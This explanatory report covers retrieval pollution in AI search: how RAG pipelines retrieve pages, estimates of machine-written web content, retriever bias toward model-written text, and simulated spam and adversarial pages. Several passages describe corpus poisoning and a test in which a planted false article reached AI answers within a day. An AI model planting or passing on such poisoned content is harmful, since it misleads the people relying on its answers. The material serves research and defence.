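# Retrieval pollution and the long-term reliability of AI answers

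## What is retrieval pollution, and how does it reach an AI answer?

Many AI systems answer a question by finding documents that seem relevant and giving them to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text. The model writes an answer from those documents, often with links. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system searches a collection called the retrieval corpus, which can be a company's support files, a hospital's guidelines or the open web. Retrieval pollution means documents in the corpus that make the answers less accurate, less varied or harder to trace to independent sources.

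The open web is the corpus that matters to most people, and its use as a source for AI answers has grown very fast. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries on Google in 2024 and 2025, across 243 countries and territories. AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google places above its links, appeared in seven of those countries and territories in 2024 and 229 in 2025. In the United States, they appeared for 42% of the queries in 2024 and 67% in 2025. Because the queries were the same in both years, the growth came from changes at Google, not changes in how people search.

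### From the question to the answer

Google's guide for website owners uses the example of someone asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds. Before anyone asks that question, crawlers (programs that follow links and copy what they find) have already visited gardening sites, and the search engine has stored the sites' text in an index. Systems built for RAG usually cut documents into chunks before indexing them. *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives the usual chunk size as no more than a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words).

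The system then often searches for something other than the user's exact words. Google describes a step called query fan-out, in which the model generates several related queries at once. For the lawn example, these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries and may send narrower ones after reviewing the first results. A page can therefore enter an answer by matching a query that the model wrote.

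A component called the retriever picks the candidates, commonly by combining two methods. BM25, the older method, matches words. A page scores higher when it contains the query's words, especially rare ones, and the formula limits how much a page gains from being long or repeating a word. Embedding retrieval matches meaning. A separate model turns each chunk and each query into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the retriever returns the chunks whose lists are closest to the query's. This method can find a page about "dandelions in turf" that never uses the word "weed", but it can miss an exact string. In Anthropic's example, an embedding search for the error code "TS-999" may return pages about error codes in general, while BM25 finds the code itself.

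After merging the two lists, many systems pass the result to a reranker, a slower model that scores each candidate against the question. In Anthropic's tests, the retriever supplied 150 chunks and the reranker kept 20. Only the chunks the reranker keeps go into the context, the text the answering model reads as it writes. The rest of the corpus, however good, has no influence on the answer.

BM25 and embedding similarity both measure how well a text fits a query, and a false page about lawn weeds can fit perfectly. Web search engines add other signals. Google says its AI features depend on its core ranking systems, which favour high-quality content, and on separate systems that block spam. Outsiders can see little evidence of how well these systems work. The final step is the answer with its citations, and OpenAI warns that these can be incomplete, outdated or wrong.

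### Why developers added retrieval, and what it costs

Researchers introduced retrieval to fix weaknesses in language models. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020), which gave RAG its name, lists three weaknesses of models that answer from training alone. They are hard to update, give little insight into where their output comes from, and sometimes invent things (hallucination). The paper's system drew on 21 million Wikipedia passages. Human judges compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, each with one clue written with retrieval and one without. They rated the retrieval clue more factual in 43% of pairs and the other clue more factual in 7%.

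A small test in that paper shows how much the system's answers depend on the documents it searches. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the system who held each, once using Wikipedia as it stood at the earlier date and once using the later version. Without any retraining between runs, the system got about 70% right when the index matched the year in question and 12% or less when it didn't. The team reasonably presented this as a virtue, since people can correct the system's knowledge by editing documents. They also noted that no external source is likely ever to be entirely factual.

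The risk of retrieval pollution depends heavily on who can edit the sources. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes the usual company deployment, in which the operator knows the indexed sources in advance and few people can add to them. On the open web, anyone with a domain name can add a page. A reader of an AI answer drawn from the open web therefore relies less on what the model learned in training and more on whoever published the pages it fetched.

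Someone faced with ten links weighs the site, the date and the tone before believing anything. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, point out that a model placed between the user and the results takes over that weighing. Early tests such as *ClashEval* (2024) give some idea of how models did it. Researchers gave models documents that contradicted the models' unaided answers. When the model had been right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When the document was right and the model had been wrong, both followed it about 90% of the time. Both results matter, because a model that ignored its documents would resist bad ones but lose the benefit of good ones.

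*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested newer models on miniature internets full of invented people and events, with a single false article placed at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though true articles were still available and it could search without limit. The fall is steeper than it would be for familiar subjects because the researchers removed questions that GPT-5 could reliably answer from memory, which left it with no prior knowledge to check the false article against. But people often use search for questions a model can't answer from memory, such as what happened last week.

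### Four sources of pollution

Polluted pages reach the corpus for different reasons, and the publisher's motive is a useful way to sort them.

Some polluting pages are a by-product of making money from advertising. A site owner who wants more pages to carry ads has a model generate thousands of gardening articles, with no particular interest in what they claim. Mitra and colleagues call this content pollution and trace it to the low cost of producing articles. When a long article took days to write, its length and polish gave readers some evidence of the care behind it, but now anyone can generate one in seconds. In *The AI Slop Loop*, Ray gives an example from search marketing, her own trade. She asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, for recent news, and it described a September 2025 "Perspective" update to Google's ranking system that never happened. Both citations led to machine-written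 posts on marketing agencies' blogs. Ray thinks a model invented the update in one article and automated sites then copied it from each other.

Commercial spam aims to get a product into an AI answer. A weedkiller company might publish a dozen "best weedkiller" lists with its own brand on top. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the wider practice of writing or placing content so that AI systems mention or recommend something, and much of it is ordinary marketing. Google's spam policy prohibits making pages for every variation of a query when the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI responses.

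Corpus poisoning means deliberately planting documents so that a system gives a chosen answer, for instance that a rival's weedkiller is illegal. People may do this for money, for political influence or simply to cause damage.

Retrieval pollution can come from honest mistakes, without any AI involved. If a gardening columnist misprints a dilution rate, other sites might copy it in good faith until the wrong figure appears on twenty pages. A filter that looks for sales talk or machine-written prose would miss all of them.

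A single falsehood can move between these groups when somebody plants it, an automated site rewrites it to fill a page, and a careful person quotes the rewrite.

### Machine-written does not mean false

A page written by a language model may be correct, and pages written by people are often wrong. False content harms an answer whoever wrote it. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the passages given to a model. A false passage relevant to the question cut accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and task, while a relevant true passage raised it. Irrelevant or filler text made little difference in nearly every case, as did rhetorical style. The experiment didn't compare human and machine authors, so it is only indirect evidence about authorship, but it gives no reason to treat authorship as a sign of error.

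Accurate pages can also pollute retrieval. Suppose every page retrieved for the lawn question is an accurate rewrite of the same popular guide. The answer will be accurate too, but it will probably lose variety by leaving out the gardener who gave up on grass and planted clover. If it cites three of the rewrites, it also loses independence, because the reader sees three sources agreeing when there is really only one. Accuracy tests don't detect either loss. In a simulation in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), accuracy held roughly steady while machine-written pages took over most of the search results.

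However, low variety does not prove pollution. Aral and colleagues found that AI answers varied less than traditional results in every category of query, and that AI search linked less often to little-visited sites. A system that condenses many pages into one answer and favors popular sites could produce both effects even if the web were unpolluted.

### Three measures of contamination

Yu and colleagues count machine-written pages at three points on the way to an answer. Pool contamination is their share of all candidate documents, exposure contamination their share of the documents retrieved, and citation contamination their share of those the answer cites. The same fractions work for planted pages. With invented numbers for the lawn question:

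| Stage | Pages | Machine-written | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool: all relevant pages | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Exposure: pages retrieved | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Citation: pages cited | 4 | 3 | 75% |

The retriever and reranker raise the machine-written share from 30% to 60%, and the model that writes the answer raises it from 60% to 75%. A single question is little evidence of bias in either step. Ten pages picked at random from this pool would include six or more machine-written ones about one time in twenty. Four picked at random from the ten retrieved would include three or more nearly half the time, so the second increase could easily be luck. Only an average over many questions can show that a system is biased toward machine-written text.

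These figures are hard to get for live products. Nobody has a full list of the relevant pages on the web, so pool contamination is always an estimate, and measuring exposure requires logs that companies control. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten relevant pages per answer and cited five. Google's Gemini models gave no clickable citation in 92% of answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o seemed to cite nearly everything it had read, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that its logs left out the pages it did not cite. An audit that counts only citations can therefore miss pages that shaped the answer.

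### How retrieval pollution differs from model collapse

Model collapse, the better-known worry about machine-written text, is the loss of diversity and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of other models. It happens in training and takes effect when a company releases a new model. Retrieval pollution requires no training. Pedro Dias, a search consultant, argues in Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Is Eating Itself & The SEO Industry Is The Source* that people had been watching the slower of the two problems, because contamination through retrieval spreads as fast as web pages are crawled.

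In January 2026, Ray posted a machine-written article on her own blog about a Google update that had never happened, adding that Google approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, AI Overviews presented the update as fact, and when she asked about the pizza, they presented that detail as true too. This single test, on a site with a good reputation in its field, shows that a false claim can reach AI answers within a day, but it does not give a success rate.

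A data void is a question that few reliable documents address, so whoever publishes on it dominates the results. Ray's invented update was the subject of one, because at first the claim appeared only on her site.

Removal can in principle be just as quick, since a system cannot retrieve a page that has left its index. A collapsed model, by contrast, keeps its defects until somebody retrains or replaces it. But deleting a page does not remove copies of it, and Ray deleted her article only after people told her that automated copies were circulating. If a developer has already collected the page to train its next model, the claim can also survive in that model after every search engine has dropped the page.

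## How much of the web is machine-written, and how much of it do AI systems read?

Researchers estimate the machine-written share of the web by sampling pages from archives and running the text through a detector, a program that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models. The two main archives are Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies billions of public pages roughly once a month, and the Internet Archive, which keeps old versions of websites. Recent estimates range from 10% to 50%, and much of the spread comes from differences in which pages each team counted.

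### Old pages, new pages and articles

The lowest estimate covers pages of every age. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2021 and July 2026. It used Open Pangram, a freely available detector that scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (machine). In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Across the 2026 samples, the share was about 9% on .com sites, 5% on .org, and 1% on .edu and .gov.

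Many of those pages are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Among pages published since then, the share was 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, according to the Pew Research Center's notes on method, so the 35% is based on at most about 1,500 of the 10,000 pages in the sample. Dated pages probably include more news and blog posts, and fewer shop listings, than the web as a whole.

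Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), from Imperial College London, Stanford and the Internet Archive, used a different method in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They drew monthly samples of English pages first archived between August 2022 and May 2025 and ran the longest paragraph from each page through Pangram's commercial detector. By mid-2025, the detector classed about 35% of newly published sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. This matches Pew's 35% partly by chance, since Pew's figure pools everything dated after November 2022 and this one covers only the latest months.

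The 50% figure comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* by Graphite, a marketing agency that sells companies help with appearing in AI answers. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Graphite sampled 55,400 English-language web addresses from Common Crawl, limited the sample to articles and listicles (articles in list form) of at least 100 words, and ran them through the detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks. The machine-written share of new articles reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, and it has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) attributes a much higher forecast to a 2022 Europol report, which put the AI-generated share of online content at 90% by 2026.

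AI text has kept growing as a share of the web as a whole, despite the plateau in new articles. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) scored 5.1 million pages in all languages for AI text, using 71 Common Crawl snapshots from 2019 to August 2026. After adjusting for detector error, they estimate that 24% of pages with a reasonable amount of text were AI-generated or AI-edited in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

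A constant share of new articles can't explain that acceleration. If half of all new pages were machine-written every year, and old pages disappeared at a steady rate, the machine-written share of all pages would rise towards half, more and more slowly. The extra growth may come from pages that aren't articles, such as product descriptions and small-business sites, or from old pages that their owners have rewritten with a model. It could also be partly an artefact of the detectors.

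| Study | Pages counted | Detector | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT, July 2026 | Open Pangram | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English sites new to the Internet Archive, mid-2025 | Pangram v3 | about 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and listicles, early 2025 to March 2026 | Pangram, GPTZero, Copyleaks | about 50% |
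| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language with at least 500 characters of text, August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, adjusted for error | 24% |

The gap between 10% and 24% is the hardest to explain, because both teams drew on Common Crawl and relied mainly on Open Pangram. The gap is wider when only English pages are compared. Pew counted English pages, while Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. Some of the gap comes from the pages each team left out. Visokay and colleagues dropped login screens, menus and other pages with little text, which make up about four in ten of the pages Common Crawl collects. They calculate that without this step the detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages, which is still more than Pew's 10%.

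Pew's cut-off was probably stricter too. Its method flagged about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT, while the method used by Visokay and colleagues flagged about 5%. Nearly all of those flags were mistakes. A stricter cut-off wrongly flags fewer human-written pages but misses more machine-written ones.

Machine text is less common on well-linked sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, which scores a site higher when many well-linked sites link to it. Among the few hundred best-linked domains, which include WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard, 12% of pages were machine-written. In the least-linked group, which includes a Louisville dog-walking service and a German hair salon, 27.5% were. The two least-linked groups account for about 79% of the growth in machine text since 2021, but they also hold about 70% of the pages. A search engine that favours well-linked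 sites would therefore return less machine text than a random sample of the web would contain.

### Correcting for detector error

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. It flags some human pages, at a rate called the false-positive rate, and it catches only some of the machine-written ones, at a rate called the detection rate. The share of pages it flags is therefore a mixture:

observed share = (true share × detection rate) + ((1 − true share) × false-positive rate)

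Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In Pew's data, for example, the detector flagged 9.35% of .com pages in 2026 and about 1.07% in 2021 and 2022. The earlier figure is a fair estimate of the false-positive rate because so few pages could have been machine-written then. If the detector catches 90% of machine-written pages, the true share in 2026 is (9.35 − 1.07) / (90 − 1.07), or about 9.3%. That is almost the same as the raw figure because missed pages and false flags nearly cancel out. In 1,000 pages, the detector would miss about nine machine-written ones and wrongly flag about ten human-written ones.

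The assumed 90% detection rate is generous. When Visokay and colleagues tested Open Pangram on RAID, a collection of texts whose authorship is known, it detected 72% of the fully machine-written English texts. At that rate, the .com share would be 11.7%, and at a 50% detection rate it would be 16.9%. Open Pangram did worse in other languages, detecting only 36% of machine-written texts in a multilingual test set.

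Human drafts edited by a model can also make the estimate too low. Suppose half of the machine-written .com pages came entirely from a model and the detector catches 90% of them, while the other half are human drafts that a model reworked and the detector catches 30%. The average detection rate is then 60% and the true share is about 14%, but anyone who assumed 90% throughout would still report 9.3%. Testing the detector on old pages would not expose this mistake, because it measures how often the detector flags human text, not how often it misses text that a model has edited.

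Detection rates for edited text vary with the detector and with how much of the text a model wrote. Visokay and colleagues ran two detectors on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written with a model's help. Open Pangram flagged 94% of them, while Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is, flagged 34%. Open Pangram would probably catch a smaller share of pages where someone had only asked a chatbot to tidy two paragraphs, because the model had typically produced about three-quarters of the words in the texts tested. Each team also set its own rule for whether such a page counts as machine-written.

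The correction also assumes that the false-positive rate hasn't changed since 2022, but it may have, for instance if people have picked up phrasing from chatbots. Visokay and colleagues allowed for a single shift in detector performance after 2021, and nearly all their versions of the calculation gave between 22% and 24% for August 2026. With no shift, the estimate was 27.7%. When they let the false-positive rate drift gradually in a smaller trial, the estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. Their published margin of error, 22.9% to 24.4%, is therefore much narrower than the real uncertainty. The rise since 2022 is more certain than the exact level.

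Agreement between studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use detectors from one company, Pangram, and these tend to miss the same texts. On RAID, the commercial model Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that Open Pangram had missed, but only 4% of those that Open Pangram had caught. The Pew Research Center's check has the same limit, since it compared Open Pangram with another Pangram model, the commercial Pangram 3.3. The two agreed on 96% of about 62,000 pages, but they would have agreed on about 90% by chance because both class most pages as human. Pangram also supported Dolezal's and Visokay's teams with research credits or a grant, though both teams report that the company had no part in their decisions.

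### What AI systems cite

For AI answers, the machine-written share of the whole web matters less than exposure and citation contamination, and outside studies mostly measure citations.

Graphite's *AI Search Collapse*, a report mainly about simulations in which models retrieve their own earlier answers, includes a high estimate. Graphite put about 1,000 questions to ChatGPT and ran the cited pages through GPTZero, which classed 38.9% of them as machine-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

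Those numbers depend heavily on the questions. About 84% were what Graphite calls entity questions, which ask for a comparison of products, businesses or people, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco. Marketers compete hardest over these questions. In January, the machine-written share was 41% for entity questions and 21% for more general ones, such as how to improve your personal branding. Weighting the two kinds equally would have given about 31%. Graphite also took some of the questions from its own prompt-tracking tool, and it counted pages that GPTZero labelled "Mixed" as machine-written. The rise between January and June is harder to dismiss, since it appeared in both kinds of question.

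In October 2025, an earlier Graphite study found that people had written 86% of the articles appearing in Google Search and 82% of those appearing in ChatGPT and Perplexity, according to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened*. If the two studies' figures were comparable, the machine-written share in ChatGPT would have more than doubled in a few months, from about 18% to 39%. That seems unlikely, and at least some of the jump probably comes from the method, since the earlier study counted articles and the later one counted every cited page.

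Graphite earns money when companies worry about their place in AI answers, so an independent check is valuable. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four AI systems 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through their ordinary web interfaces. They extracted the text of 19,154 of the 26,266 cited sources and ran it through Pangram, which classified about 16% of those sources as machine-written. The share was 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

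The ChatGPT figure is less than a fifth of Graphite's. One reason is that its denominator seems to include sources whose text the researchers couldn't extract. If they could read the same proportion of ChatGPT's sources as of the rest, the share among readable pages would be about 10%. Allaham and Diakopoulos also left out pages that Pangram marked as only possibly AI, while Graphite counted mixed pages. Still, the subject of the questions probably matters most, since someone asking about a vaccine will often get a government page, while someone asking for the best running shoes will get a listicle.

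Allaham and Diakopoulos treat their 16% as a minimum. They tested Pangram on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishers of machine-written "slop", and it missed 31% of them. If it missed the same proportion of the cited pages and wrongly flagged none, the true share would be about 23%. Nobody has confirmed that all 105 were machine-written, so the miss rate is uncertain.

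Blocking a few bad sites wouldn't remove most of these pages. The flagged pages came from 1,754 domains, and two-thirds of those domains contributed only one page each. The 25 domains that the systems cited most often supplied 2.9% of the flagged pages.

Comparing these figures with the 24% for the whole web cannot show whether AI systems avoid machine text or seek it out. For a question about vaccines, the figures should be compared with those for other pages about vaccines, which none of these studies counted.

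### Encyclopedias, newspapers and scholarly papers

Some collections matter more than their size suggests because AI systems use them often. In the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, the most cited site was the English Wikipedia, followed by PubMed Central, the US government's free archive of biomedical papers.

The best-known measurement of machine-written text on Wikipedia is from 2024. Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff ran two detectors on new articles, setting the cut-offs to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. The detectors flagged about 5% of the English articles created in August 2024. This figure covers only that month's new articles, and most of Wikipedia was written before ChatGPT existed.

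Jenna Russell and colleagues examined 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025. Visokay and colleagues report that about 9% of the articles showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers.

Fabrication is a concern in scholarship. In 2024 Jutta Haider and colleagues searched Google Scholar for phrases that ChatGPT tends to leave behind, such as "as of my last knowledge update". They found 139 papers whose authors had apparently used ChatGPT without saying so, many of them about health, the environment or computing. Google Scholar listed these alongside reputable research. The search could find only papers that still contained such phrases, so 139 is a minimum, and it can't be used to estimate the share of papers with undisclosed ChatGPT use.

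Detectors are of limited help in judging whether a page is reliable. In the audit of AI citations, Pangram flagged some pages on PubMed Central, and Allaham and Diakopoulos couldn't tell whether those pages were good or bad. A sound paper that a scientist ran through a chatbot to improve the English can trigger the same flag as a paper with invented data.

### How much of it is false?

Only one of these studies, by Dolezal and colleagues, tested whether the web becomes less accurate as machine text spreads. They had a model extract up to five factual claims from each site, and 50 people recruited online checked the claims against established sources. The team found no significant relationship between the share of refuted claims each month and the amount of machine text in that month's sample. In the team's survey of American adults, however, about three-quarters of respondents said they were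 coming across false information more often as AI content spread.

This is only partly reassuring, because the test was small. Fifty people checked five articles each, which covers at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight for each month of the study. With so few months to compare, only a fairly strong correlation could have reached significance. A false claim also counted as an error only if a checker found evidence against it, so an invented detail about an obscure product could easily have been marked "not enough evidence". And because the test compared whole months, it did not measure whether machine-written pages were wrong more often than human-written ones.

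The same study did find a loss of variety. Pages were closer to each other in meaning in months with more machine text, and the similarity score was 33% higher among machine-written sites than among the rest (0.070 versus 0.053, where 1 would mean identical). Both scores were low, as one would expect from pages picked at random from the whole web. Some of the difference may come from subject matter, if people use models mostly for a narrow range of commercial topics.

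Pew, Graphite, Visokay's team and the audit of AI citations counted machine-written pages without checking whether the claims on them were true. Nobody has yet compared the accuracy of machine-written and human-written pages in a large sample of those that AI systems cite, so the share of this text that is false is unknown.

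## Do search systems favour machine-written pages?

Audits of live AI search can't show whether a system favours machine-written pages, because auditors don't know which pages were available to it. Researchers avoid this problem by building their own collections and pairing every human text with a machine-written version.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues ran the first such test in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2023). They took 5,183 scientific abstracts and about 110,000 Wikipedia passages from before language models were widespread, and had the model Llama 2 rewrite each one. ChatGPT also rewrote the abstracts. Neither model saw the search questions, so neither could tailor its rewrites to them. The researchers and some colleagues compared originals with rewrites for 50 questions from each collection, without knowing which was which, and nearly always judged the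 two equally relevant.

The team mixed originals and rewrites together and ran the search questions. A neutral system would put a relevant original first about as often as a relevant rewrite. These are the results for the abstracts and Llama 2's rewrites:

| System | Relevant original came first | Relevant rewrite came first |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 26.7% | 21.0% |
| ANCE (embedding retriever) | 15.3% | 24.7% |
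| TAS-B (embedding retriever) | 20.0% | 31.7% |
| Contriever (embedding retriever) | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| BM25, then the MiniLM reranker | 21.3% | 32.7% |
| BM25, then the monoT5 reranker | 19.7% | 39.7% |

Dai and colleagues used the term "source bias" for the tendency to rank machine text higher. To compare systems, they subtracted the machine-text score from the human-text score and divided the result by the average of the two. For ANCE this gives (15.3 − 24.7) / 20 = −47%, where the minus sign means that machine text ranked higher. Over the top five results, ANCE's figure was only −14%, so much of the effect came from which of two near-identical texts ranked first.

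### Predictable text or training data?

Dai and colleagues suggested two causes. One was focus. A mathematical breakdown of the texts' embeddings showed that the rewrites concentrated more on a few main themes and carried less stray detail. The other was perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p), where p is the probability the model gave to each word in its context

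If a model gives every word in a text a probability of one in ten, the text's perplexity is 10. Language models tend to pick likely words, so their text has low perplexity. Embedding retrievers are usually built on language models such as BERT, so they might score predictable text higher.

*Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested this by varying the rewriting model's temperature, which controls how often it picks less likely words. Lower temperatures gave more predictable rewrites, which ANCE scored as more relevant. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was stronger than −0.8 in all three collections.

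The team then tried to separate the effect of perplexity from that of meaning with a two-stage regression. The first stage predicted each page's perplexity from whether a person or a model had written it, and the second related that prediction to the relevance score. Lower perplexity significantly raised the score in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and collection. But this method works only if authorship affects the score through perplexity alone. Rewrites also differ from originals in length and vocabulary, and the regression would count the effects of those differences as effects of perplexity.

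A more direct test went against the theory. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, used each retriever's own encoder to measure the perplexity of an original and its rewrite, then checked whether the more predictable text also got the higher relevance score. It did about half the time, as expected by chance, and 42% of the time for one version of Contriever.

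Xion and Nejdl found a better explanation in how developers train retrievers. An embedding retriever usually learns first from unlabelled text and then from questions paired with passages that people have marked as answering them. These pairs most often come from MS MARCO, a large public collection of search questions from Microsoft. All four embedding retrievers in the original study had gone through this second stage. Contriever ranked human text higher before this second stage, by 20% on the abstracts and 18% on Wikipedia, but ranked machine text higher afterwards, by 26% and 23%.

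Some of their other evidence is weaker. When they trained a retriever called AugTriever on MS MARCO themselves, the share of questions for which it ranked a relevant abstract first fell from 46% to about 10%. Because the training made the retriever so much worse, we can learn little from it about the effects of normal training.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 sets of questions. They measured how much of the top five results machine and human text each filled, giving higher places more weight. The five retrievers trained mainly on labelled pairs favoured machine text on every set, though usually only slightly. On average, machine text filled about 55% of the weighted places, compared with 50% for a neutral retriever. General-purpose embedding models had no common tendency. GTE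 favoured machine text on 13 of the 14 sets, while BCE favoured human text on 12.

They attribute this preference to the labels used to train retrievers. Passages that people marked as answers in MS MARCO were more predictable than the rest and used slightly more specific words. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to recognise marked answers by their style will also favour machine text.

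To test this, Huang and colleagues changed only the wrong answers used in training. When they used passages that people had marked as answers to other questions, right and wrong answers came from the same pool, so style was less of a clue. Machine text's lead over human text in the top five then fell from about 10 percentage points to 2, although the retriever also became worse at finding relevant passages. Perplexity correlated only very weakly with relevance scores (−0.02 to −0.03), so it can be at most a small part of the shortcut. The team considers labelled training a plausible contributor to source bias but doesn't claim it is the only cause.

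### Who writes the query

BM25, which has no training of this kind, ranked human text higher in most of the early tests. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, traced this to the wording of the queries. BM25 scores a page higher when it shares words with the query, and people who search tend to use the same words as people who write.

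The team had GPT-4 reword the queries for eight collections. BM25 ranked human text higher in all eight with the original queries, but GPT-4's wording reduced that advantage in every collection and significantly reversed it in two. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is the strongest possible preference for human text, the score for a collection of informal forum answers fell from 0.37 to 0.01.

Word matching gives human-written pages some protection when a person types the query, but much less when a model writes it, as often happens in AI search.

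### When a language model chooses

Some systems use a general-purpose language model to rerank results. In a 2025 experiment, Laurito and colleagues had five models choose between a human-written and a machine-written description of the same product, scientific paper or film. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

Models seem to share a preference for machine-written text, rather than each favouring its own. Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* and found that a model chose its own text only about 2 percentage points more often than the general appeal of that text would predict, with a margin of error from −1 to 5 points. The shared preference could help machine-written pages regardless of which model wrote them or which model ranks them.

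The bias may not extend to every task. In a preliminary test for *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) found no evidence of bias related to machine-written text when models judged how relevant a passage was to a query. That task is closer to what a search system does than choosing between two product descriptions.

### The NAVER experiment

In most of the retrieval tests, the machine text was a plain rewrite of human text. Content farms instead write pages to rank well in search results. Yu and colleagues, at the South Korean search company NAVER, simulated this with 1,000 questions from MS MARCO. For each question, they collected ten real pages through Google and had GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, write 20 spam pages by merging random combinations of the real ones. They told the model to act as a search-marketing specialist and work in rare keywords from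 the real pages.

Each question's pool gained one machine-written spam page in each of 20 rounds, so the machine-written share rose from zero to 20 of 30 pages. In each round, a ranker (BM25 in one version, GPT-5-nano in the other) picked ten pages. GPT-5-nano then wrote an answer with citations, and a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, checked it against MS MARCO's reference answer.

A separate run replaced the spam with adversarial pages. The generator wrote these without seeing the real pages, first drafting them as clickbait and then swapping the names and figures for plausible wrong ones.

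The share of machine-written pages retrieved depends partly on how many are in the pool. A preference weight removes that effect by comparing the odds of exposure with the odds in the pool:

preference weight = [exposure / (1 − exposure)] / [pool / (1 − pool)]

When half the pool was spam, the pool odds were 1 and BM25's exposure was 68.1%, so the weight was 0.681 / 0.319, or about 2.1. This means a spam page was about 2.1 times as likely as a real page to reach the top ten. A weight of 1 would mean no preference.

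| Pages added | Ranker | Pool | Exposure | Citation | Preference weight | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | BM25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | 68.2% |
| None | GPT-5-nano | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | 68.4% |
| Spam | BM25 | 50% | 68.1% | 76.8% | 2.1 | 69.1% |
| Spam | BM25 | 67% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 2.1 | 67.7% |
| Spam | GPT-5-nano | 50% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 3.2 | 70.9% |
| Spam | GPT-5-nano | 67% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 2.0 | 70.2% |
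| Adversarial | BM25 | 50% | 24.3% | 0.1% | 0.3 | 66.8% |
| Adversarial | BM25 | 67% | 19.0% | 0.5% | 0.1 | 65.6% |
| Adversarial | GPT-5-nano | 50% | under 0.1% | 0% | near 0 | 69.0% |
| Adversarial | GPT-5-nano | 67% | 0.1% | 0% | near 0 | 67.9% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5-nano favoured spam more strongly than BM25 did. That was true when half the pool was spam, but by the last round GPT-5-nano's exposure was slightly lower than BM25's. After five rounds, the weights were only 1.5 for BM25 and 1.6 for GPT-5-nano. But there were then only five spam pages for ten places, so the weight could not have exceeded 2.

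The answering model also cited spam disproportionately often. With BM25 as the ranker and a pool that was half spam, the odds that a cited page was spam were about 1.6 times the odds for a retrieved page. With GPT-5-nano as the ranker, they were only about 1.2 times the odds.

### Better pages or machine-written pages?

Yu and colleagues present the spam result as machine-written content overwhelming the ranking signals, but some of the preference may have been for better pages. In a check with GPT-5-mini, 67% of the spam pages were correct, compared with 52% of the real pages, probably because each spam page merged several sources.

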